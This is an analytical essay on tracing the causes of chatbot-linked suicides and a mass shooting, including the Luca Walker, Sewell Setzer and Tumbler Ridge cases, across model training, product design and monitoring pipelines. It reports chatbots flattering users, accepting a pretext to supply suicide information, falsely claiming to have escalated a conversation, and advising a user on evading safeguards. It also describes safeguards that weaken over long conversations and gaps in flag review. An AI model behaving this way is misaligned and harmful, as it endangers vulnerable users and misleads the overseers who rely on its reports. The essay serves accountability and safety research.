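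Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe daily return as a measure for comparing finished versions, and do not report that training rewarded it directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* makes a stronger claim, citing their work as evidence that OpenAI "systematically optimized" ChatGPT for retention. But choosing among finished versions can have a similar effect to a reward signal, because a company that builds many versions and keeps the one people return to most will tend to keep whatever trait brings them back. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. They often do, but a delusional user may also come back every day.

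The most important difference is that OpenAI described the March version, GG, as having "more balanced responses", while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had complained at the time that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

If the thumbs-up signal was new in April, it cannot explain flattery in a version from March. OpenAI's published analysis may therefore explain why HH was worse than GG, but not why both versions were prone to flattery. One possible cause of that shared tendency is training on user preferences. According to The Decoder's account of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. A small preference for agreement in those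 choices could have had a large effect, but the report does not date the comparisons or link them to GG.

Sycophancy in versions before HH matters more for investigating deaths, because HH was the default for only a few days. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, so an investigator who found sycophancy in his transcript would have to look for its cause in earlier versions.

### Evidence that OpenAI has not published

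Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, offered another explanation at the time. He wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law. That would be a product cause. OpenAI reported that a new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the model the next day, which suggests that the first prompt was not the whole cause. The improvement doesn't prove that the first prompt was even part of the cause, because a new prompt can suppress a disposition that the old one did not create. OpenAI could separate the effects of the prompt from those of the model by running HH and GG with each system prompt, but it has published no such comparison.

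Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also noted that the update followed a year in which many safety researchers left OpenAI and the company reportedly cut the time for safety testing. Neither the postmortem nor the newspaper names these changes as a cause of the April failure. They may have contributed, but nobody has shown that a larger safety staff would have had a sycophancy test ready. Investigators may still obtain some of the missing records. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena covering user retention and model sycophancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*.

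OpenAI has published more of its evidence in a harmless case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. Staff later found that two thirds of the mentions were in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, though these made up only 2.5% of all replies. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per reply with that personality as without it.

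This looked like a product cause because the personality had its own system prompt. Staff then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI concluded that a reward meant for one setting had changed the model's behaviour in others. The model's replies then went back into its training data, which probably strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so by then the cause was in the model itself.

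Sycophancy is much harder to trace than a word, which software can count. But the same comparison would show which reward signals favoured flattering replies if readers or a classifier marked those replies first. The goblin example is also a reason to look beyond training on crisis conversations, since a reward for warmth in casual chat might affect how a model answers someone in danger.

### The death of Luca Walker

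Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, died by suicide on 4 May 2025. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reported evidence from the inquest that he had asked ChatGPT for information about suicide hours before his death. A police detective testified that the chatbot was built to suggest organisations that could help, but that Luca had "sidestepped that, which ChatGPT accepted", and it then gave him the information. The coroner said that Luca had told ChatGPT the questions were for research, and that it seemed to show some concern about them but did not stop the conversation.

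His parents had not known he was struggling. The court heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had been a "formative" factor. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*, states that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death", but the reported evidence shows only that he received the information, not whether he would have lived without it.

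OpenAI had finished withdrawing HH several days before the conversation, so if Luca was using the default model, the reply came from the restored March version. Sycophancy may also be the wrong description of the fault, because a model can accept a stated purpose too readily without flattering anyone.

The reply has three possible explanations: the model accepted a pretext, OpenAI's written policy allowed the answer, or the user evaded a safeguard. The user's evasion is the weakest candidate for a root cause, because a company cannot change the fact that people who are thinking about suicide often hide it, but can change how its model responds to a claim of research. The evasion was a contributing factor, much like Adam Raine's claim that he was writing a story.

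The policy is a more plausible cause. The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to "assume best intentions" when a request was ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that a user could sometimes reframe a question to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse, and classed this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Its example was a shopkeeper asking how shoplifters work. OpenAI argued that withholding all knowledge that could be used for harm would be impractical. That argument is weaker for suicide, because the person who evades the safeguard is also the person it is meant to protect.

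The document also kept the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, with no exception for research. Its example of a direct question about methods called for a refusal and crisis resources. The instruction to assume good intentions did not override a set of specific limits, which included the self-harm rule. The policy is best read as forbidding the answer Luca reportedly received, but the passage on reframed questions could have led someone to a different conclusion. OpenAI scores replies partly on whether they follow the Model Spec, so an ambiguity there could affect the rewards and shape how the model tends to respond.

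On the reported facts, the most likely cause is in the model. Engineers can test its behaviour without knowing whether it in some sense believed the pretext of research. With the activity log and the original model, OpenAI could replay the conversation without ChatGPT's system prompt and memory. If the model still gave the information, its tendency to do so would not depend on either. Removing only the claim of research would show how much difference the pretext made. Removing the earlier signs of danger as well would show whether they had affected the model's response.

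OpenAI should test the policy separately. It could mix the reply with others on the same subject and ask the people who grade its training data whether each one followed the April 2025 rules, without telling them that a user had died. If the graders approved the reply, the fault would lie in the policy or in how OpenAI taught them to apply it. If they rejected it, the model had failed to learn a rule they understood. If they disagreed, the rule was probably too unclear to produce a consistent reward.

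## Causes in the design of the product

A *product cause* is a choice about features, personas, session length, defaults or business targets that would endanger people even if the company improved the model. An investigator can look for one by putting a model that behaves better into the unchanged product and checking whether the danger remains.

The sleepless driver's saved note does not clearly meet this definition, because it did little harm in the replay with the older, sounder model version. An app that offers romantic role-play to 13-year-olds is a clearer case, because a better model might just make the role-play more convincing.

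### Evidence for each kind of product cause

An investigator can test the effect of *memory* by replaying the conversation without the stored notes, first on the original model and then on a better one. Memory can also do harm if the service stores a user's tastes but not the warning signs. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that a later conversation may look harmless without the signs of distress from an earlier one, which is why it introduced safety summaries. It reported that safe replies improved by 39% in tests spanning several conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no starting rate, so the size of the gain is unclear. An investigator can check for this fault by adding the missing warning signs to the model's input and seeing whether the reply changes.

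A *companion persona* is a character that the chatbot plays, such as a friend, a therapist or a figure from fiction. Investigators can test whether the persona contributed to the harmful replies by running the same messages with and without the character's description. If a better model still gives those replies because the role requires them, the persona is a cause in the product's design.

*Prompts to continue* can lengthen a conversation that the user might otherwise have left. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes buttons that appeared after each reply from the company's search chatbot and suggested what to ask next. A company could show such buttons to a random half of its users, then compare how long the two halves talk and how often signs of distress appear. A model can also prolong a conversation by ending its replies with questions, and removing the buttons would not stop that.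 Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's testers found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o "too eager to keep the conversation going".

For *access by minors*, the evidence includes the birth date on the account, the app's age rating, and anything the user wrote about their age or school. The investigator also needs to know what, if anything, the product withheld from children.

A missing feature can also be a cause. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his conversation, and a working report button would have let him report it himself.

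### Why the length of a session matters

*Unlimited sessions* are the hardest of these causes to judge, because a long conversation can go wrong even if every reply is quite safe. Suppose that each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n replies is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

| Replies | Each fails 1% of the time | Each fails 0.1% of the time |
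|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Even a model ten times as reliable would fail at least once in about a quarter of 300-reply conversations, a realistic length for a heavy user such as Adam Raine.

Real failures are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are may be too high or too low, depending on why they are related. They may cluster in certain conversations. Suppose that replies never fail in nine conversations out of ten, but fail 10% of the time in the tenth. The average failure rate is still 1%, yet only about one in ten of the 300-reply conversations contains a failure, and that one contains about 30. A company that knows only its average failure rate cannot tell whether many users are getting one bad reply each or a few are getting dozens.

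The failure rate may also rise as the conversation continues. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

A cap on session length helps if the failure rate rises as a conversation gets longer, or if the cap leads people to talk less overall. Suppose the first reply has a 0.01% chance of failing, the second 0.02%, and so on up to 3% for the 300th. One session of 300 replies then has a 99% chance of containing a failure, while ten fresh sessions of 30 replies have a 37% chance of containing one between them. If the rate stayed at 1% throughout, splitting the session would not reduce the risk, because the user would still receive 300 replies. Each new session must also start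 fresh, and a memory feature could undo this by carrying over the old conversation's influence.

### The Bing cap, and two remedies for one fault

In February 2023, soon after opening its new Bing chatbot to early users, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week. It reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or stray from its "designed tone" when users provoked it. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone.

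Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its answer. It also cleared the context after each session. In a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users asked for longer chats, so Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and planned to raise them further. In April it was still limiting turns to address what it called "conversational drift". Neither of the first two posts gives the rate of bad replies, so outsiders cannot tell how well the cap worked.

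Microsoft suspected two causes in the model but responded by changing the product. OpenAI relied more on training. In October 2025, it published a 40-turn test of how GPT-5 responds to requests for self-harm instructions, which Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed fairly steady.

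OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in such conversations. If that means up to 5% of replies fail, independently of one another, then as many as 87% of 40-reply conversations could contain at least one failure. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary ones. But Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped to test GPT-5 that October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

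Whether the degradation of safeguards in long sessions is a model cause or a product cause depends on which remedy is available. If the company can train a model whose safeguards hold up, it is a model cause. If the company cannot yet do so but can shorten sessions, leaving them unlimited is a product cause. In February 2023, Microsoft could shorten sessions but could not yet train such a model. OpenAI was probably in the same position in the spring of 2025, when Adam Raine died, and moved towards being able to train one that autumn. An investigator who records only "the model degraded" may overlook a limit that the company could have imposed the same day.

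A cap that ends a chat after five turns does little harm to someone searching for a restaurant, but it may deprive someone in despair of their only company. Morrin and colleagues note that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely, and that people who contact crisis lines often improve while they stay in touch. They do not treat this as proof that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Still, a company that cuts off users in crisis should test what happens to them afterward, and offer them a person to talk to before the session closes.

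### The death of Sewell Setzer

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The fullest official account is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the suit could proceed. At that stage the court had to accept Garcia's allegations as true.

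According to the complaint, Sewell talked to several characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to figures from *Game of Thrones*. One of them, Daenerys Targaryen, asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with the character. He spent more time alone, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his troubles to social media.

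His parents took away his phone on 23 February. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He died shortly afterwards.

The published exchange is incomplete. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed other statements her son made in his last minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed them as trade secrets. She also testified that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help.

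Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* that the model put staying in character and keeping the user engaged ahead of safety. Their explanation fits the messages, but they did not test Character.AI's model. "Come home" is also an ordinary line in a love story, so a classifier that scored only the last message would probably have missed the danger.

Investigators could test the explanation by replaying the conversation with a safer model, using the same character description and history, including the suicidal thoughts. If that model dropped the role and responded to the danger, Character Technologies could have prevented the original reply through training. If it stayed in the role, the persona would be a cause in the product's design. Replaying the history with both models, but without the suicidal thoughts, would show whether those thoughts had affected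 either model's reply.

### Garcia's claims about the design

In her complaint, Garcia blames several design choices. The characters used human mannerisms such as stuttering and "Uhm", displayed dots as if they were typing, and often insisted they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. She testified that the company also encouraged long conversations and built a memory that captured "a psychiatric profile" of children.

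Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so an accurate age check would still have let a 14-year-old in. The low age limit, or the lack of a safer version for teenagers, is therefore a more plausible cause of the death than the missing age check. The character's human mannerisms matter most if Sewell believed it was real, as Garcia alleges. The full transcript might show whether he ever asked the character if it was real, and how it answered.

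Users could also write their own characters by supplying a name, a description and a definition. The complaint alleges that these characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is true, an investigator who blamed a character's author would miss most of the cause.

In May 2025 the court let most of the claims proceed. It treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. This division is similar to the one between product and model causes, but not identical, because a model's trained tendency to flatter could count as either a design choice or expression. The court also wrote that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". It based that conclusion on allegations it had to accept, which nobody had yet tested against evidence.

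No trial did so either. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the court had dismissed the suit after the parties agreed to settle. They had 90 days to finalize the terms or reopen the case. The agreement covered several families' suits. The companies did not disclose the details, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

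### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from its main feature, open-ended chats. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the ban would take effect by 25 November 2025 and that the company would introduce age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. Mashable reported that the company's chief executive at the time explained the ban by citing OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. Character.AI thus changed its product to address a weakness that OpenAI was trying to fix through training.

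A new owner can reverse such a change much more easily than it can retrain a model. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could undo them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, which will keep operating. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) reported that the sale excludes minors' accounts and data, but that exclusion alone does not stop the new owner from admitting minors again. The court had not yet held its hearing on the sale.

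### What the OpenAI and MIT study can show about heavy use

Several of these design choices could do harm by making people use a chatbot more, so it matters whether heavy use is itself harmful. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people recruited to use it daily. OpenAI's new voice mode, which sighed and paused for breath, had prompted the research. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

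The voice result is evidence against one suspected product cause, at least for the average user over a month. The heavy-use result is harder to interpret because participants largely chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use it more. Both could be true, with each making the other worse. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, perhaps by giving some participants a daily limit.

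OpenAI could run a similar test on a much larger scale with ChatGPT's break reminders, which offer "Keep chatting" as one of two buttons. It could withhold them from a random group to learn whether the reminders shorten sessions and whether users feel better afterwards.

The trial was also far too small to measure rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include one or two such users. At the world's average suicide rate, researchers would have to run a month-long trial of that size more than 100 times to expect one death. The study gives reason for concern about heavy use, but an investigator cannot use it to determine whether heavy use contributed to a particular death.

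### The "Code Orange" memo

A business target can be a product cause if it leads staff to choose riskier features or reject safer ones. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to the company's internal messages.

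OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published two months before the memo, the company says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also confirms that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

The memo's target is consistent with that policy as written. A count of daily users includes each person once, whether they ask one question or talk all night, so the target does not directly reward long sessions. But it does reward getting people to return every day, and a person who takes a week's break from an unhealthy attachment lowers the count as much as one who leaves because the answers were poor.

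Protecting the most attached users need not conflict with growth, since ChatGPT would lose only 0.15% of its weekly users if all of them left. Changes that affect everybody are more likely to cause a conflict. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor, and by mid-October Sam Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Customers can now choose its personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

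The memo cannot have contributed to deaths that came before it, including those of Adam Raine and Luca Walker. Daily return was already an important measure when OpenAI launched its sycophantic update in April 2025, but that does not show that the measure influenced any particular reply. An investigator would need records of product decisions, especially any in which staff weakened or postponed a safeguard because a test showed fewer people coming back. The company could then replay the conversation with the rejected version to see whether it would have given a safer reply.

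## Causes in deployment, monitoring and human response

The company still had a chance to step in when the sleepless driver in the invented case wrote that he would drive until morning. A classifier scored his message but checked only for talk of self-harm and rated the danger as low. No warning appeared on his screen, and nobody at the company read what he had written.

A *deployment cause* is a failure of the monitoring, thresholds, staffing or escalation rules around a chatbot in a foreseeable situation. An investigator can look for one by asking whether different monitoring would have led someone to act in time, even with the same model and product. Although a classifier is itself a trained model, a fault in it counts as a deployment cause because it is used to monitor the conversation.

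The situation has to be foreseeable, since otherwise every death would count as a failure of monitoring. The driver's case meets this test because OpenAI has publicly described almost the same danger. Distress in general was foreseeable long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 an app called Replika was using OpenAI's language model to run chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

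### The path of a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence. Automated tools, including classifiers, scan what users write. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It may also alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress.

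A flag can stop at any point along the way, and each point leaves a different record.

| Stage | How the flag can stop there | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier scores the message | No classifier covers this danger, or the score is below the threshold | The score, and the threshold on that date |
| Software puts the flag in a queue | The rules send such flags nowhere, or the queue is too long | The time when somebody opened it |
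| A reviewer reads the conversation | The reviewer misjudges it or sees too little of it | The decision, and the messages the reviewer saw |
| Specialists investigate | The case does not meet their criteria | Their written assessment |
| Someone decides whom to tell | The rules forbid a referral, or a manager refuses it | The reasons, and any dissent |
| The company sends a warning | It has no contact, or reaches the wrong person | The message and any reply |
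| The recipient responds | The police or parents do nothing, or act too late | Police or family records |

The process can fail about half the time even if every team in it does fairly well. If each of the seven stages independently passed on 90% of the cases it should, only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% would get through all of them.

The remedy also depends on the stage at which the process failed. If OpenAI's systems flagged Adam Raine's messages at the time, as his parents allege, then a lower threshold for flagging them would have changed nothing, because the failure came after the messages were flagged.

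Outsiders can usually see only what a user wrote and whether an alert followed. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported a test of OpenAI's parental alerts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. If each account had a 25% chance of producing an alert, 12 accounts in a row would produce none only about 3% of the time, so the true rate was probably lower. The classifier might have missed the messages, or a reviewer might have mistaken a new account with no history for a test, and only OpenAI's records could show which.

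### How a threshold sets the workload

Lowering a classifier's threshold finds more people in danger and also flags more people who are not. *Sensitivity* is the share of at-risk users that the classifier flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of everyone else that it flags. The number of conversations for people to read is:

flags = (at-risk users × sensitivity) + (other users × false-alarm rate)

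Suppose 1.35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and each flagged user has one conversation to read. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each conversation and reads for 30 hours a week can review 180 a week. The classifier's accuracy at each threshold is invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | At-risk users flagged | Other users flagged | Reviewers needed |
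|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 1,280,000 | 8,990,000 | 57,000 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 1,080,000 | 900,000 | 11,000 |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 675,000 | 90,000 | 4,200 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low identifies about 200,000 more people at risk, but adds about 40 false alarms for each of them. The high threshold produces few false alarms but misses half of the people at risk.

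Even a perfect classifier would flag 1.35 million people, and the company would need 7,500 reviewers to read their conversations. Any company of this size therefore has to rank the flags by urgency and handle most of them automatically, such as by showing the user a crisis line.

Ranking flags by urgency can also filter out people in grave danger. Suppose a second model picks out the most urgent 1% of the middle row's flags, which leaves about 20,000 conversations and needs only 110 reviewers. If the first model flagged 80% of the people in the gravest danger and the second keeps 60% of those, reviewers read the conversations of only 48%. An investigator who checks only the first model's threshold would overlook the cause of most of the missed cases.

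### OpenAI's reviewers

In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team looked for child exploitation material, which the law requires companies to report, but not yet for users in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by November the company was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

The earlier gap may well have been a deployment cause of the deaths that spring. A classifier may have scored self-harm accurately, but the team that might have acted on the scores was working on other problems. The remedy would have been to assign someone to act on them, which is much quicker than retraining a model.

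A review team can be too small for the number of messages it has to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This is a journalistic account, and OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process doesn't give the number of reviewers or how long a flag waits.

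Even a small shortage of staff can make reviews come too late to help in an emergency. Suppose that reviewers can read 9,000 conversations a week and 10,000 are flagged. The backlog grows by 1,000 a week, so after nine weeks a newly flagged conversation waits a week if reviewers take them in order. The log will eventually show that someone reviewed the conversation, and an investigator who doesn't compare the times of the flag and the review may record that this stage worked. Reading the most urgent flags first would help the people in those conversations, but the least urgent flags might then never be read.

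### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

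Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described what the company says it knew in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

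The Next Web (2026) reported that about a dozen company employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but leadership overruled them. O'Leary mentioned no disagreement in the letter. Both versions could be accurate, and the review notes from that June would show what each person argued. If reviewers recognised the danger and managers refused the referral, more training for reviewers would not address the cause.

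OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shootings, a police spokesman told CKOM. The provincial government said OpenAI had asked it for an RCMP contact, iNFOnews reported. This suggests the company had no established way to reach the right police force, so even if it had decided in June to report the account, the report might have been delayed. O'Leary promised direct points of contact.

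The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. O'Leary does not say whether that account had produced any flags. Messages closer to February might have shown the imminent planning that reviewers had not found in June.

By O'Leary's description, the early stages worked, since the classifier detected the account and people read it. The case went no further than the decision about whom to tell, and the system for catching repeat offenders later failed.

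### The changed referral rule

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer" the account to the police if the company discovered it today.

OpenAI may also have failed to apply a new reporting rule to old cases. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and the attack had taken place only 16 days before the letter. If the new rule was already in force when the attack happened, it called for reporting the account, but OpenAI would have had to review earlier decisions whenever the rule changed. In March, Solomon asked for a similar review. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every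 message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

The claim that OpenAI would now report the account also comes from people who knew what its owner had done. OpenAI could test it by mixing the June 2025 record with those of 1,000 other accounts it had banned for violence, and asking reviewers who do not know the case to apply the current referral rule to them all. The rule would be fairly precise if the reviewers referred Van Rootselaar's account and five others, but if they referred 500 others, it would have caught hers mainly because it refers about half of the accounts.

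The Tyee (2026), a Canadian online magazine, objects that OpenAI still decides alone whether to refer a case, now "with a faster trigger". The objection to OpenAI deciding alone is fair, but it doesn't show that the new criteria are worse. An outside body could address this objection by regularly checking a sample of cases, including ones the company chose not to refer.

### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

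In April 2026 Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. In September the province sued the company in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

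That is an allegation about what the police would have done, and the public evidence is mixed. Officers already knew Van Rootselaar through earlier contacts about her mental health, and firearms had previously been seized from the home, according to My Mountain View Now's *RCMP identify suspect in Tumbler Ridge shooting that left 9 dead*. A report from OpenAI could have made those earlier contacts look more serious. But the police had acted on warning signs before, and that did not prevent the attack.

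B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) states that officers had never previously seized the shotgun they believe the shooter used at the home, or the main firearm they believe she used at the school. They did not know where the school weapon came from. If she obtained it after June 2025, a search that month could not have found it.

The failure to report therefore probably removed a chance to intervene, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026) said in July that the criminal investigation was still open and that a coroner's inquest would follow. The officers could testify at an inquest about what they would have done with a report, which OpenAI cannot learn from its own logs.

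Those logs may also reveal a fault in the model. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI has a fault to correct in training as well as in its referral rule.

### The Florida State University suit

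OpenAI has taken a different position on a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman is suing the company in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about his plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

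OpenAI could not easily argue that it "could not have known" about Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had read the account. It can say only that what they read did not reveal an imminent attack. In the Florida case, "could not have known" might mean that the messages contained no sign of a plan, or that they did and nobody looked. An investigator could run OpenAI's classifiers from April 2025 on the gunman's messages and check whether any flag reached a queue. If the classifiers found nothing and clinicians who did not know the outcome also saw no danger, OpenAI's argument would be strong. If a flag went unread, OpenAI had the information and failed to use it.

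OpenAI can deny having a legal duty to warn and still choose to warn the police in some cases without contradicting itself. Even if it has no legal duty, engineers can still ask whether a better escalation rule would have helped.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". The total alone cannot support that claim, because it would be the same if most of the referrals had been mistaken.

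That is about 15 referrals a week from a service with some 900 million weekly users. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation for the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. The gap does not prove that OpenAI reports too little violence, because software can match an image against known abuse material, but someone has to judge whether a violent message is a plan, a story or a burst of anger.

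Rijo describes one of the cases that OpenAI cited, in which a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer's chats over two months allegedly included plans to kill his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A referral should contain both sides of the conversation. If the lawyer is right, the police could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged the man or treated the exchange as fiction.

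OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The reports would be most useful if they gave the number of flags at each stage and what police found when they followed up.

### The case against more escalation

Violent attacks are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 81 planners and about 90,000 innocent people. If the company sent every flag to the police, it would report roughly 1,100 innocent people for each planner, and officers would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

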